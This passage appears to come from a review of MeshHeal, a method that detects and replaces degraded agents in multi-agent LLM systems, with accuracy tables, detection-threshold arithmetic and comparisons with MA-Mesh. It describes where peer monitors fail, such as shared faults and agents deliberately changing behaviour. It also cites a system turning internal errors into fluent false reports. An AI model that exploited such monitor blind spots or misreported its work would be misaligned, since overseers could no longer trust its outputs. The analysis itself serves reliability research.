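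Takeover corrected 15 of 32 wrong final answers and made one of 32 right answers wrong. Of the other 17 wrong answers, it changed 3 to another wrong answer and left 14 unchanged. At these rates, takeover improves accuracy if fewer than about 94% of the answers it handles were already right. The numbers of right and wrong answers may be equal because the researchers chose them that way. If not, half of the final answers that the committee rejected were right.

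Other systems may not achieve such a favourable ratio. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a critic model that predicted failures accurately (AUC 0.94). Its interventions either had no effect or lowered performance by up to 26 points, because they also disrupted runs that would have succeeded. MeshHeal's reviewers had an easier job because they could replace a small model's work with a much larger one's.

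The researchers then removed parts of the review process on BBH. Accuracy during the fault fell from 90.0% to 84.4% without takeover, and to 86.5% with a single reviewer instead of the committee.

The experiments did not include a version that reviewed and replaced outputs but never excluded an agent, so the effect of exclusion on accuracy is unknown. With an even split of the work, five out of nine tasks would involve at least one of the two degraded agents. Review and replacement might still have been enough without exclusion, because 86% of tasks in which takeover replaced a partial result ended with the right answer. In that case, exclusion would mainly reduce the number of calls, by up to seven for every output that needs a committee and a takeover.

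### Milder faults

Replacing a 120-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter one is an extreme fault. Alone, the small model answered only about a fifth of the BBH questions correctly. The test with Gemma-3-4B is closer to an ordinary decline, and it was harder for the systems that check or vote. The table shows the change in accuracy on BBH when two agents degraded.

| System | Weak model Llama-3.2-1B | Weak model Gemma-3-4B |
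|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 89.9% to 90.0% | 92.9% to 90.5% |
| Symphony-Coord | 89.6% to 88.9% | 91.7% to 86.5% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 89.6% to 89.4% | 91.7% to 82.9% |

The better of the two weak models did more damage, probably because its mistakes were more convincing. MeshHeal still lost the least and used 57,000 tokens per task, compared with 101,000 for Symphony-Coord. With the second model pair, whose strong model was weaker than the first pair's, Symphony-Coord scored slightly higher during the fault (78.6% to 78.2%) but used nearly twice as many tokens.

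A fall in accuracy from 85% to 55% could be even harder to detect. Suppose reviewers score right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, the normal level is 0.85, healthy neighbours have no average shortfall and the minimum of 0.10 applies. Then *z* exceeds 2.0 whenever at least three of the last eight answers are wrong. This happens in 78% of windows for the degraded agent, but also in about 10% of windows for a healthy one.

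If consecutive updates are for different types of task, a healthy agent would cross the limit twice in a row about once in 100 answers. The CUSUM test with a threshold of ln 1,000 gave a false alarm about once in 9,000 answers. MeshHeal's reviewers gave healthy agents low scores about 5% of the time, so false exclusions are less likely there than in this example. An operator with noisier scores would need a longer window or higher limits.

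### What the tests leave out

Every skill that A3 or A5 had was also available from two healthy agents, so exclusion never removed a skill from the system. The researchers measured tokens but not waiting times, so the tests can't show whether the remaining agents would have been overloaded.

The researchers copied the six agents to build networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, then degraded a third of the agents. MeshHeal excluded all the degraded agents, and accuracy stayed between 80% and 83% even when each agent had only a few neighbours. However, the larger networks kept similar safeguards. Every agent had a healthy neighbour that could review its work, and every ability was available from a healthy agent within three steps.

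The peer comparison also assumes that the peers represent normal performance. A3 and A5 had no ability in common, so two of the three agents with a given ability were always healthy. If two of the three degraded, they would still stand out against the healthy one, but each would get about half its reviews from the other degraded agent. The detector would miss an equal decline in all three, as it would any shared fault.

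Chen and colleagues chose the limits of 1.2 and 2.0 by trial, to balance detection delay against false exclusions. They then used the same values for every benchmark, model pair and network size, which is reassuring. The agents received a list of all the task types and the abilities each one needs, and they picked the right pair every time. They would probably make some wrong choices on new kinds of task.

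The swapped model makes every call worse from one task to the next. Real faults, such as Anthropic's 2025 routing error or a broken tool, can be patchier. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of eight weeks of incidents in a working agent system, the failures that went unnoticed longest arose between components, for example between the code repository and the deployed software. The system could turn an internal error into a fluent but false report. A strong reviewer can recognise the work of a model with 1 billion parameters, but it may have no way to tell that a well-written report is based on the wrong data.

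An agent might also change its behaviour on purpose. Past performance may not be a reliable guide when agents can adapt or coordinate their answers, so *MiniRep* rates each agent on its current behaviour as well as its record. MeshHeal also reviews every output, but none of the agents in its tests tried to deceive the reviewers.

### Other systems from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of MeshHeal yet. The closest alternative, described in *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026), replaces a failing agent instead of excluding it and waiting. Each agent has a monitor that checks its outputs against the requirements of its role and returns feedback when an output falls short. If an agent fails several times or doesn't reply in time, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised role description.

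The tests of this system used GPT-4.1-mini and covered software development, graduate-level science questions and questions that require tools. One test scrambled agents' prompts by replacing, deleting and shuffling words. Another combined this with corrupted messages and agents that stopped at random. The main comparison was with the combined Challenger and Inspector, the two defences from the earlier experiments on faulty agents.

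| Task | MA-Mesh, scrambled prompts | Challenger and Inspector, scrambled prompts | MA-Mesh, all faults | Challenger and Inspector, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 65.3% | 19.3% | 65.7% | 1.6% |
| Web software | 53.1% | 12.5% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Questions with tools | 26.5% | 20.8% | 24.4% | 3.7% |
| Science questions | 62.5% | 52.4% | 61.5% | 16.3% |

MA-Mesh was also slightly cheaper, at $0.17 per task against $0.20. On web software with all faults combined, removing peer checks cut its accuracy from 49.8% to 17.6%, and removing replacement cut it to 4.1%. Replacement was bound to matter in that test because some agents had stopped working altogether.

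Replacing an agent is a good remedy for a scrambled prompt, since the new agent starts with a clean one. It would not help with a degraded backend, the kind of fault MeshHeal's tests imitate, unless the new agent also ran on another model. MA-Mesh identified 81% to 94% of the agents with scrambled prompts, but this measure doesn't count healthy agents that it replaced by mistake. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee and colleagues also assume that the monitors and the meta-agent never fail, whereas MeshHeal's tests degrade an agent's reviews along with its other work.

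Two other designs cover parts of the same problem. Cruz's *VIGIL* collects evidence about agents across many sessions to find slow changes that monitoring single sessions would miss. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes each agent responsible for checking the work it delegates and recovering from failures.

Existing systems often don't act on the faults they detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems, using AI tools to help label them. In a third of the runs, something detected the fault, but the response never removed the faulty state. The sample contained only failed runs, so it would have missed most cases in which a response worked. Still, most of the runs contained unused evidence that could have stopped the failure. MeshHeal's fixed rules address this by triggering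 a replacement when a committee score is low, so no agent has to decide that one is needed.
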